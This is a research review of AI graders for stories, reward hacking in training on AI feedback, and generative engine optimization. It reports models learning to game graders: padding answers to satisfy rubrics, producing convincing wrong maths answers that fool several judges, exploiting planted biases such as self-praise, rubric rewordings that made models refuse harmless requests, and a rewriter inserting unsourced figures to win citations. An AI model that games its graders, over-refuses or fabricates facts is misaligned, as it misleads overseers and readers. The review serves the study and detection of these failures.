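*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,133 sets of four stories. The best existing model, GPT-4o, chose the preferred story in 66.3% of sets, against 25% for random choice. One reward model chose it in only 14.9%, so it must have consistently favoured something the benchmark counts against a story. Existing models did significantly worse when the preferred story was human-written, and Xia and colleagues conclude that these models tend to favour AI stories.

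The benchmark's design makes that conclusion less secure. In the sets that included a human-written story, the researchers assumed that it was the best of the four and asked annotators only to verify this. They dropped 91 sets because the annotators were unsure and kept the other 509, so they report no case of an annotator preferring an AI story.

The remaining 624 sets contained only AI-written stories, which four language models ranked before annotators judged them. Where those rankings largely agreed, as in 394 sets, annotators checked the combined ranking and left it in place if they couldn't decide. AI graders had an advantage on the AI-only sets because other AI graders had helped set the answers. One widely used grading method picked the preferred story in 94% of these sets and in 54% of the sets with a human story. Some of that drop may come from bias towards AI prose, but some may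 come from the language models' role in setting the answers.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) had people score all the texts in their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in eight genres, all written by AI models. The researchers removed texts with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length, so that the two versions should differ only in creative quality. They kept a pair if at least two of three trained annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale.

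On these pairs, the average accuracy of 14 AI graders was 53.9%, and that of seven reward models was 58.2%. Random choice would give 50%. (Two of the reward models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error, so the second average may be slightly off.)

The best reward model reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. It reasons before it scores, and *Beyond Correctness* attributes its results to this reasoning. But the three reward models that reason first averaged only about 65% across both languages, and AI graders that reason did no better than those that don't.

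Accuracy also varied widely by genre. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on 72% of the pairs of English poems and 22% of the pairs of English scripts. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 25 pairs of poems and 23 of scripts, so one grader's score on one genre is unreliable. Still, 13 of the 14 AI graders scored below 50% on the English scripts. They seem to share a preference for something in scripts that the annotators marked down.

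AI graders did much better in Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), *LitBench*, which used only human-written stories. The benchmark contains 2,480 pairs of stories from the forum WritingPrompts and treats the one with more votes as better. That story was always posted later, so it had less time to collect votes, and the researchers balanced the pairs for length. The best AI grader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time. The best reward models, trained on more than 43,000 other pairs from the forum, reached 78%.

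Fein and colleagues then tried the graders on AI-written stories. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, used one of their reward models to pick the best and the worst, and asked 46 people to compare the two. People chose the story the reward model rated best 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. That preference is real but modest for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

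The difference matters because a model in training usually learns from comparisons between its own outputs. A grader's accuracy on human-written stories may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it can guide a model that writes stories.

### Training a model on a story grader

Using a reward model to choose among finished stories can help readers. Xia and colleagues trained a reward model for stories and had it choose from 16 versions written for each of about 100 premises. People had ranked all 16, and the model's choice ranked below another reward model's in fewer than 30% of head-to-head comparisons. An earlier model, trained to prefer the original human stories to AI ones, stayed below 30% accuracy on the researchers' benchmark, possibly because it learned to spot surface signs of human authorship instead of quality.

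Training the writer itself on a grader's verdicts allows the grader's errors to build up. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied this with Qwen3 models of various sizes:

1. The writer produces two stories for the same prompt.
2. A grader compares them in both orders and picks one.
3. Training makes the writer more likely to produce stories like the winner and less likely to produce stories like the loser.
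4. The updated writer produces new pairs, and the process repeats.

Raychev and colleagues used a larger grader as the reference for quality. They had trained it on 21,000 story pairs from LitBench, and it matched Reddit's votes on 79% of pairs it was not trained on. They then compared smaller graders that reason before giving a verdict with smaller graders that answer immediately. On a fixed test of human-written stories, the reasoning graders matched the reference more often at every size.

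Graders that reasoned before answering usually trained worse writers than graders that answered immediately. In seven of eight matched settings, the grader that answered immediately trained the writer that received the higher peak rating from the reference. The average difference across all eight was 126 Elo points, which normally means winning about two comparisons in three. Among versions of a single reasoning grader, too, one that agreed with the reference 79.2% of the time trained a better writer than a later one that agreed 82.3% of the time.

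The two kinds of grader were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. A more likely general cause is the problem the reward-hacking survey describes, in which the writer shifts to kinds of text that the grader judges less reliably. That would fit the results, but Raychev and colleagues didn't measure it.

The writers' style also converged. One writer, trained by a grader that answered immediately, opened 94% of its stories with the same line at the point where the reference rated it highest. The grader's verdicts do little to discourage this repetition because each one compares only two stories for the same prompt. A person who read fifty of the stories would notice the repetition, but not from a single story. It isn't clear whether the grader rewarded that opening or the writer settled on it for some other reason.

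No person judged these stories, so it is also unknown whether readers lost anything. The reference was a language model trained on Reddit votes, and even its ranking of the two kinds of grader is uncertain. When a different Qwen model compared stories from two of the settings, it chose the story from the immediate-answer setting in 42 of 80 pairs, close to an even split. The reference also answers immediately and comes from the same model family, so it may have favoured writers whose graders resembled it.

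### Predictable prose and the grader's taste

Convergence could reinforce itself if training makes a model's prose more predictable and also leads the model, as a grader, to score predictable prose higher. Each new writer would then be graded by a model that rewards a narrower range of prose than the last grader did. Nik Khah and Bahreini looked for this effect with the same copies of OLMo-2 and Zephyr.

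They measured how predictable a story was by having another model read it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The less probability that model gave to the token that came next, the higher the surprise. Stories from both models became more predictable after training. To a base model from the other family, OLMo-2's stories were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising per token, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less.

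To measure taste, they had each copy compare 200 pairs of stories by the other family and fitted this formula:

*p* = *a* + *b* × (difference in surprise) + *c* × (difference in log length)

Here *p* is the probability that the grader picks the first story over the second. If *b* is negative, the grader prefers the more predictable story. When the question was which story is better, *b* was −0.057 for OLMo-2's base model. The two stories in a pair differed in surprise by 0.40 on average, so predictability shifted *p* by only about 2.3 percentage points.

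Training barely changed this. OLMo-2's *b* was −0.069 at the end, while Zephyr's moved the other way, from +0.024 to +0.076. The results don't statistically rule out a shift towards predictable stories of up to 2.7 points on an average pair, or about 5 on the widest pairs. Training had clearer effects when the graders were asked which story was more creative: they became more likely to pick the longer one and more sensitive to the order of the two.

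These small models show little sign that the grader's preferences narrow along with the writing. But even a grader with unchanging preferences can push a writer towards a template if the writer trains on its judgments for long enough. Raychev and colleagues trained their writer for about 460 steps.

Nearly all of the drop in surprise came while the models were learning to imitate example answers, before they trained on any preferences. Prose can therefore become more uniform without being optimized for a grader's score. A researcher who compares only a base model with the finished assistant could mistake this change for style drift.

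Predictable prose isn't necessarily worse to read. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality, and couldn't. When they read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable story in six. Three of the less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic, such as a river that appears on a map but, according to the next line, hasn't existed for centuries. The result isn't conclusive, because the only two readers had designed the study and judged so few pairs. Still, a fall in surprise is clearly not enough to show that readers are worse off.

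## Watching for drift when a model is trained on AI feedback

In the story experiments by Raychev and colleagues, a model wrote pairs of stories and was trained toward the one its grader picked from each pair. Developers train models in much the same way on medical answers, explanations and everyday chat. If the grader consistently favors a certain kind of writing, hundreds of small updates can shift the model's writing toward it.

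### One round of training

Implementations of RLAIF differ, but a round often goes like this:

1. The developer gives the model a prompt, such as a question about a medicine.
2. The model writes several answers, often eight.
3. An AI grader scores each answer, usually against a rubric, which is a written list of what a good answer should contain.
4. The training program compares each score with the average for that prompt. It makes the answers above the average more likely and the answers below it less likely.
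5. A penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

This version, which compares answers within a group, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Over many rounds the program looks for the model π that maximizes

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here *r* is the grader's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and E is the average over π's answers. KL measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π₀, and β sets the weight of the KL penalty.

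The grader's taste enters through *r*. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat the score as a sum of three parts:

*r* = quality + bias + noise

The noise tends to average out, but the objective rewards bias exactly as much as quality. Suppose a model writes four answers and the grader adds 2 points for a style that only answer B has:

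| Answer | Value to people | Bonus | Grade | Grade minus average | Same, without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 | +1 | +1.5 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 9 | +2 | +0.5 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 | −1 | −0.5 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 5 | −2 | −1.5 |

Training now pushes hardest toward B, although people would get more from A. If all four answers had the favoured style, the bonus would raise the average along with each score and cancel out. A grader's preference for a style therefore affects training only where the answers to a prompt differ in that style.

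The penalty can't separate taste from quality either. In theory, the model that maximizes the objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(*r*/β). Between two equally good answers, a bonus *b* therefore multiplies the odds of the favoured one by exp(*b*/β), which is about 7.4 when *b* is 0.5 and β is 0.25. A phrase that earns this bonus but has no connection with quality would go from 1% of answers to about 7%, or from 30% to about 76%.

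### Early work on AI feedback

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on AI judgements guided by a fixed set of written principles (*Constitutional AI*). A year later, Lee and colleagues compared AI feedback with human feedback. In 2024, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* trained a model on its own judgements.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* showed that optimizing a model too hard for a proxy score could lower its real score. According to a summary in Wang (2026), *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the problem was less severe with larger reward models, and the size of the model being trained made little difference, though the experiment compared only two sizes.

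### A score that rises alone

The sign of drift is a grader's score that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality stalls or falls. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, produced an extreme case with grade-school maths problems, whose answers a program can check. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training question and judged them itself, without seeing the correct answer. Training then moved it toward the answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's step-by-step reasoning, and marked its answers to 1,319 test problems with an answer key not used in training.

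After two rounds the model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%. Its accuracy stayed at about 20%, which left a gap of 0.74 between the pass rate and the truth. Zhou breaks this gap down as follows:

gap = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *m*

Here *a* is accuracy, *f* is the share of wrong answers the grader accepts, and *m* is the share of right answers it rejects. Since *f* can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − *a*, which is 0.80 in this case. Training had brought the gap most of the way to that limit.

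However, the gap was already 0.51 before training, because the untrained model accepted about 65% of its wrong answers. Training added the other 0.23. A single measurement would have shown only that the grader was lenient, so a developer has to measure the gap at several points to see whether the model is learning to exploit that leniency.

The bound also explains why capable models can look safe in this test. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy was 84% before training and the gap afterwards was only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, there was no gap in the grader's favour. Chance also affects the result. In a repeat with Google's Gemma-3-12B, only three of five runs showed the inflation.

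To attribute flat accuracy to the grader, a researcher also needs to know how much accuracy would have risen with a perfect grader. When Zhou tested this by rewarding correct answers directly, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy no longer widened. Wang ran a similar control with two smaller models, after training them against separate graders in 12 combinations. In those combinations, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 points, although the graders accepted more answers wherever Wang logged this. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 5.4 points for the larger of the two models, so the grader was at fault for that model's flat accuracy. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy may have been due more to the short training run.

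### Why other graders accepted the same errors

A grader from another company may also miss these mistakes. Zhou found that Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57% of the trained model's wrong answers, up from 48% before training, and Gemma-3-12B accepted 92%, up from 76%. A panel that passed an answer only when Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accepted it still passed 55% of the wrong answers.

Zhou's explanation is that a grader with no answer key judges how plausible an answer looks, and different models find the same things plausible. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three graders accepts 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Each grader then accepts half the wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but because they all respond to plausibility, they do so 26% of the time. Once training has made every wrong answer look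 plausible, the figure rises to 51%.

Wang's results suggest that different graders are fooled by only some of the same wrong answers. Those that fooled the weakest Qwen grader rarely fooled a small Llama model, and those that fooled stronger Qwen graders sometimes fooled it.

Even a strong outside grader may not be an independent measure. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that when models were trained against graders that reason before answering, the models scored well with a stronger "gold-standard" grader, partly because they had learned to write answers that deceive other graders. They did well on a popular AI-graded benchmark for the same reason.

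Zhou closed the gap by having the grader solve each problem without seeing the model's answer, then accept that answer only if it matched the grader's own. When this verdict was the reward, the grader accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three training runs. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the change removed the false progress but didn't improve the model's maths. Telling the grader to recompute the answer wasn't enough, because it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer first cut that to about 1%, even when it could see the model's answer.

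### From wrong answers to style

Most of the evidence on training with AI feedback concerns correctness, not style. Zhou's remedy works only on problems with one checkable answer, and the question of how a paragraph should sound doesn't have one.

The clearest stylistic case comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a report on automated systems that review contracts and code. In one system, a model flagged problem clauses in contracts and explained each decision. An AI grader compared the explanations with those of human reviewers, and an optimizer, also a language model, rewrote the reviewing model's instructions to raise the score. The grader gave great weight to certain standard terms, so the optimizer changed the instructions to require a rigid preamble full of those terms in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model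 was no more precise at finding defects.

The old score may also have been too low. Wahi describes a correct explanation that the same kind of grader failed because the explanation lacked a standard phrase. Some of the jump could come from explanations that were already sound and now contained the expected words. The new wording was still there for the grader, and lawyers now had to read a formulaic preamble before each explanation. Wahi doesn't report whether they minded. The test sets for this kind of review had at most 19 cases. The optimizer changed only the instructions, so restoring the old instructions would undo the drift.

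Wahi also shows how a grader can look better than it is. For a separate task, rating code quality, he tuned a grader's instructions on 15 software directories that senior engineers had scored. The grader gave exactly the same score as the engineers 80% of the time on those 15, but agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54. Another model, which Wahi had calibrated to the engineers, supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54, so the second figure mostly measures agreement with that model.

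Length is easier to track than boilerplate. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write how-to instructions, with and without an extra reward for staying close to a reference text's length. With the length reward, Qwen3-8B scored 48.6 and wrote 97 tokens on average, about the same as the references. In a preliminary run without it, the model scored 67.0 and wrote 149 tokens. *How2Everything* calls this verbosity hacking, which may be right, but some of the extra words could be useful steps, and a developer can't identify those from the score.

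Some of the habits people dislike in machine prose may come from human raters. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examined raters' choices between pairs of responses in four preference datasets, controlling for length. Responses containing "rather than" were more likely to be chosen in both datasets with human raters, but in only one of the two with AI graders. Reward models also scored a sentence higher when it included a "rather than" clause, mostly because the clause added text. The increase tended to be larger for uses that an annotator had marked as annoying. People may favor a phrase when they compare two answers but tire of it after seeing it many times, so replacing the AI grader with human raters might not get rid of it.

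### Which tastes a model picks up first

Wang and colleagues built known preferences into a grader to see when a model would learn them. They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. One grader scored quality, and a second added 0.5 points if an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a particular format, good wishes to the reader, or praise for itself. They recorded the two scores separately, so they could see when the bonus began to drive training.

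The model exploited the planted taste in six of the eight combinations. For those six, the researchers also checked whether the feature was associated with successful answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature appeared more often in successful answers than in failed ones.

| Task | Planted taste | Early odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
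|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

In both tasks, features associated with good answers spread sooner, probably because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including incidental phrases. Self-praise was associated with poor answers, so early training discouraged it. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is worrying for anyone monitoring style, because the first features to spread would be those that look most like part of good writing.

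The damage depended on which preference was planted. On a health benchmark scored out of 100, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without any planted preference scored 47.4. Training with a preference for good wishes gave 43.2, losing most of that gain, and a preference for self-praise gave 36.1, lower than the untrained model. Scores on a general writing test fell from 4.5 to 3.3 with self-praise, but they also fell to 4.1 without any planted preference, so part of that loss had another cause. Models did all the scoring, so these results don't show how human readers would have rated the answers.

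A taste can matter only if the model sometimes produces what the grader likes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which flaw a model would exploit first by multiplying two rates, both measured before training:

exposure = how often the model produces the pattern × how often the grader accepts it

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of them and gets past the grader 30% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A pattern that appears in 1% and always gets past the grader is rewarded about 2.6 times, so the first pattern should spread sooner even though the grader catches it 70% of the time.

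In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first, while the pattern that the grader accepted most often came first in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When few answers in a group succeed, a trick that works scores far above the group's average, so the update toward it is large.

These patterns were worthless answers to maths problems, and Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in the model's earlier training. Without that step, the model produced them only 19 times in about 175,000 responses, too rarely for any to spread. Ordinary models already produce plenty of headings, hedges and compliments, so if the same rule applies to style, even a weak preference for one of these in the AI feedback could make it spread quickly. Lyu and colleagues also trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which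 may have made exploitation easier.

### What sets the pace

Better graders limit exploitation. In Wang's 12 combinations, graders that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled by a smaller share of wrong answers in the end (a rank correlation of −0.69). The larger grader within each model family was fooled less, but size was a poor guide across families. On a scale from 0 (no more fooled than at the start) to 1 (completely fooled), graders with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

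It is less clear what determines how soon a model exploits its grader. One theory is that this happens sooner when the grader is only slightly more capable than the model. But in two comparisons that Wang chose in advance, the grader with the bigger advantage was fooled sooner. Wang's twelve combinations were too few to separate the effect of the grader's own quality from that of its advantage over the model. Like Lyu and colleagues, Wang also did not penalize the model for moving away from its starting version.

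### How the rubric's wording gets into the model

Training a model with a grader can make its answers worse even when the grader applies its rubric correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a strong grader, then asked three leading models to compare its answers with those of the untrained model. These models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when not given it.

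The answers became much longer during training and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. When the three models rated answers on seven-point scales without the rubric, they scored the new ones 1.07 points higher for completeness but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. The rubrics are the likely cause, since about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should include and only 9% to errors or content it should avoid. Nobody can list every way to pad an answer, though the facts that belong in it are easy to list. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is only correlational, and the judges were again models.

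Small changes to a rubric's wording can also shift a model's style. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, searched for rewordings that kept a grader's accuracy on the benchmark used to approve it but made it worse on other data. The grader's agreement with human preferences on that other data fell by up to 9.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 27.9 for harmlessness. In blind comparisons, human judges tended to prefer the new rubrics to the originals.

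Ding and colleagues then trained models on the grades. Models trained under the reworded rubric won only 24% to 43% of comparisons against those trained under the original, as judged by another model. In one example, a rubric that favoured brevity led to one-word answers where a short explanation would have helped. In another, a rubric that treated not engaging as the safest choice led the model to refuse harmless requests.

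Ding and colleagues were looking for harmful wordings, so these figures show what can happen rather than what usually happens. When they instead tried only to improve the rubric on the benchmark, the same grader's agreement with people on the other data fell by 1 to 5 points in three of four tests and rose by 2 in the fourth. A well-meant edit can therefore shift a grader's preferences without a visible change on the benchmark, but the shift is usually much smaller.

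### Grading protocols that train better

The form of the verdict matters as well as the rubric. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained two small models on medical and scientific questions and compared several ways of asking for a grade. Each comparison covered 16 combinations of model, grader and test:

- Rating each criterion from 0 to 10 gave better-scoring models than a true-or-false verdict in 10 of the 16.
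- Giving the verdict before the written critique did best in 12, ahead of critique first or no critique at all.
- Grading each criterion separately beat grading them all at once in 10.

Many of the differences were small. Ratings probably did better because they produce fewer ties. If all eight answers to a prompt get the same grade, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from them. Ratings weren't consistently more accurate than true-or-false verdicts, so the most accurate grader doesn't always train the best model.

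The result on critiques seems to conflict with Wahi's. When he had his code grader write an explanation before scoring, its agreement with the reference scores rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. But he measured a large model's agreement on code quality, while Zhang and colleagues used smaller graders and also measured the models they trained. A weak grader's mistaken critique could lead it to the wrong verdict.

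In these comparisons, "better" means a higher score from a larger model that applies a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such scores can rise while answers become padded and less accurate, so a protocol that seems to train better may only be better at producing answers that score well on rubrics. Finer ratings could also let a grader's stylistic preferences affect scores more, since a slight preference can turn a 7 into an 8 but will rarely change a rating from false to true. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

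### Reading the training log

A developer can catch some of this early by recording more than the score. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) plots the grader's score alongside the average length of the answers, their distance from the starting model and how varied the model's word choices are. Sudden changes can reveal a collapse. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the distance from the starting model rose sharply, because the grader accepted empty openings as correct answers. Length alone isn't a reliable warning sign, though. The convincing wrong answers from Zhou's Qwen model were shorter than before on average, while the Gemma runs that went wrong produced longer ones.

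Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no outside grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the developer measures how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without it. As training takes effect, the model behaves more similarly with and without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models gave their highest scores, while the training grader's score kept rising to the end or close to it. But those three models were also applying the rubric, so the check can show when a model has stopped learning the rubric, but not whether the rubric is any good.

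Gradual changes in style are hard to see in a single answer because each answer may read well on its own. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compares answers from early and late in training, looks for a feature that has become more common, and then narrows down when it began. The agent found the planted preference in all six runs where the model had exploited one, and its estimates of when the feature began were off by an average of 20 training steps. Monitors that looked at each step separately missed three of the six.

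## Rewriting web pages for AI search

Website owners also optimize text for AI readers, but they get far less feedback than a developer training a model. The developer can read the grader's score for every answer, while a website owner can see only whether an AI search engine's answer cites the page, and has to guess why.

### From a question to a citation

Suppose a shop has a page about removing limescale from kettles, and someone asks a generative search engine how to do it. Once the engine has found and ranked its pages, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, the paper that gave the practice its name, have one model summarize each page and another write the answer from the summaries. Some engines skip the summaries and write from the text of the pages. Either way, the shop's page can drop out before anyone sees it. Martinez expresses its chance of a citation as a product:

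P(citation) = P(the engine searches the web) × P(it retrieves the page, if it searches) × P(it cites the page, if it retrieves it)

Even the first of these probabilities can be low. In one audit that Martinez reviewed, ChatGPT answered without searching the web in 57.8% of runs.

Suppose the three probabilities for the kettle page are 60%, 10% and 50%, so the engine cites it for 3% of relevant questions. If a rewrite raises the last probability to 70%, the citation rate rises to 4.2%. But if the new wording also makes the page harder to find, and the retrieval probability falls from 10% to 7%, the citation rate drops to 2.9%. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out that experiments usually fix the set of retrieved pages in advance, so most would miss this loss.

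### Two measures of visibility

Aggarwal and colleagues measure visibility mainly by how much of an answer cites a source. The simpler version is the source's share of the words:

word share = words in the sentences that cite the source ÷ words in the whole answer

If a sentence cites several sources, each gets an equal share of its words. The second version also multiplies each sentence's word count by e^(−*p*/*n*), where *p* is the sentence's position and *n* is the number of sentences, and then rescales the results so that the sources add up to 100%.

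Here is an invented answer to the kettle question, with two sources:

| Sentence | Words | Sources | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the kettle with equal parts of vinegar and water. | 10 | A | 0.717 |
| Boil it and wait an hour. | 6 | A and B | 0.513 |
| Then rinse it twice, because any vinegar left behind will spoil your next cup. | 14 | B | 0.368 |

Source A gets 10 + 3 = 13 of the 30 words, or 43%, and source B gets 3 + 14 = 17, or 57%. With the weights, A gets 10 × 0.717 + 3 × 0.513 = 8.7 and B gets 3 × 0.513 + 14 × 0.368 = 6.7. Rescaled to total 100%, A has 57% and B has 43%.

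Aggarwal and colleagues based the weights on the assumption that people pay most attention to the start of an answer. That assumption comes from studies of clicks in ordinary search results, and they didn't test it on people reading generated answers. For their third measure, "subjective impression", GPT-3.5 rather than people rates each citation on seven qualities, including how likely a user is to click it.

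Because the shares add up to 100%, any source that gains visibility takes it from the others. A rise in visibility therefore doesn't show whether the answer has improved.

### The first experiment

Aggarwal and colleagues tested nine rewriting tactics on 1,000 questions. For each question they took the top five Google results and had GPT-3.5 write an answer from them. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had GPT-3.5 rewrite it with one of the tactics, and generated the answer again. The table shows the page's average position-adjusted share.

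| Tactic | Share of the answer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 19.3% | |
| Add quotations | 27.2% | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| Make the text more fluent | 24.7% | +28% |
| Cite sources | 24.6% | +27% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7% | +18% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0% | +14% |
| Use an authoritative tone | 21.3% | +10% |
| Use unusual words | 20.5% | +6% |
| Add keywords from the question | 17.7% | −8% |

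The claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%" refers to a gain of 7.9 percentage points for the best tactic, on pages the engine had already retrieved. It doesn't mean that 40% more people will visit the page.

GPT-3.5 did all the rewriting, so some of the gain could come from the preference for machine-written prose that Żatuchin found across models. But that preference can't be enough on its own, because GPT-3.5 also rewrote the pages with added keywords, and those lost visibility. Separating the effect of machine prose from the effect of optimization would require a control page that a model had polished but not optimized for citations. *GEO-Flag* (2026), a project on detecting optimized pages, includes such controls, comparing 2,000 optimized pages with human-written, AI-polished and AI-generated ones.

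The added facts are more worrying. On a page about robots and jobs, the rewriter inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement", and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. On another page, it credited a figure about Swiss chocolate to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and visibility rose by 132.4%. Aggarwal and colleagues don't show where the 70% or the survey came from. Martinez notes that the experiment had no strong safeguard against false additions.

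Aggarwal and colleagues also tried rewriting all five pages at once. When every page cited more sources, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility on average, and the top page lost 30.3%. They see this as a chance for small websites to compete with large companies. It could be, but readers of the answer benefit only if the pages that gain visibility deserve it.

### Learning an engine's preferences

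The nine tactics were educated guesses. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, introduced AutoGEO, a system that learns an engine's preferences from its answers:

1. For each question, it finds the two retrieved pages that differ most in visibility.
2. A language model explains the difference and condenses the explanation into short insights.
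3. The model merges the insights from all the questions into candidate rules.
4. It removes rules that are vague or unreliable.
5. A rewriter receives the remaining rules as "quality guidelines" for the page.

Many of the rules resemble ordinary writing advice. One is to cover the topic comprehensively. Another, for research questions, is to explain causes and mechanisms. The rules for shopping questions call for step-by-step instructions and clear recommendations. The rules for engines built on Gemini, GPT and Claude models overlapped by 79% to 84%, so a page tuned for one engine would largely suit the others. The rules for shopping questions and those for more general questions overlapped by only 35% to 40%.

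AutoGEO's rewrites gained far more visibility than the nine tactics did. On research questions with a Gemini engine, they raised the page's share from 20.2% to 43.8%, while the best of the older tactics reached 27.8%. Wu and colleagues also trained a small model to do the rewriting, using GRPO, which compares answers within a group. They rewarded the model for gaining visibility, following the rules and keeping the page's key points, and its rewrites raised the share to 38.5%. The engine's choices shape the model's writing as an AI grader's judgments do in RLAIF.

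A rule can raise visibility without improving the writing, and some systems deliberately choose rules for their effect on visibility rather than on quality. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) gives the instructions for a similar rewriter, which require the model to keep rules about what the engine verifiably prefers and to drop "generic writing-quality advice that does not specifically raise citation probability".

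People who read only the engine's answer never see the rewritten page, so rewriting harms them only if it makes the answer worse. Wu and colleagues tested this with automated scores. With the Gemini engine, answers to research questions scored slightly higher for clarity (62.0, up from 60.1) and insight (53.8, up from 51.1). They conclude that rewriting does not make the answers less useful.

Their results for an engine built on Claude 3 Haiku don't support that conclusion. For research questions, clarity rose there too, from 60.6 to 62.8, but precision, which measures how faithful an answer is to its sources, fell from 96.5% to 85.0%. On the questions from the first GEO experiment, it fell from 83.5% to 78.8%. Precision rose for shopping questions, but some of those figures appear to be in the wrong columns. A person reading the research answers would probably notice that they were clearer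 but not that they were less faithful.

### Smaller gains and saturation

The original tactics do less for newer engines. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated them with gpt-oss-120b, a more recent open model from OpenAI. Adding quotations raised a page's share from 20.0% to 22.0%, a relative gain of 10% instead of the original 41%. Adding statistics raised it to 23.1%, and AutoGEO raised it to 27.2%.

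*Think Before Writing* (Liu and Xu, 2026) found that the result also depends on who wrote the page. On human-written pages, ten methods raised visibility by an average of 0.99 percentage points, from 18.72% to 19.71%. Much of that average came from AutoGEO, which raised visibility by 4.13 points. The nine original tactics averaged a gain of 0.64 points, and one of them, using unusual words, lowered visibility by 2.38 points.

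On pages written by a language model, all ten methods lowered visibility:

| Engine | No rewriting | Nine original tactics | AutoGEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 10.9% to 12.2% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.9% | 4.6% to 5.6% | 5.7% |
| Qwen-plus | 5.2% | 2.8% to 3.7% | 3.4% |

Liu and Xu explain this as saturation. A rewrite may fill gaps in the structure or style of a human-written page, but a model-written page is already fluent, so further changes only make it repetitive and less natural. If they are right, simple rewriting will achieve less as models write more of the web.

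However, the human-written pages were ordinary search results, while the model-written ones were advertisements. The instructions for the advertisements required the brand name in every paragraph, a sense of urgency and a closing call to buy. Polishing an advertisement may have a different effect on engines than polishing an article. To test saturation properly, researchers would need human and model versions of the same kind of page.

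The model-written pages could still be improved. Liu and Xu's own method, FeatGEO, generates a new page instead of editing an old one. It searches for the best mix of 13 features, such as the number of headings, the density of statistics and the strength of the authoritative tone. Its advertisements reached 18.3%, 15.4% and 10.2% on the three engines. If there is a ceiling, it applies only to the simple tactics.

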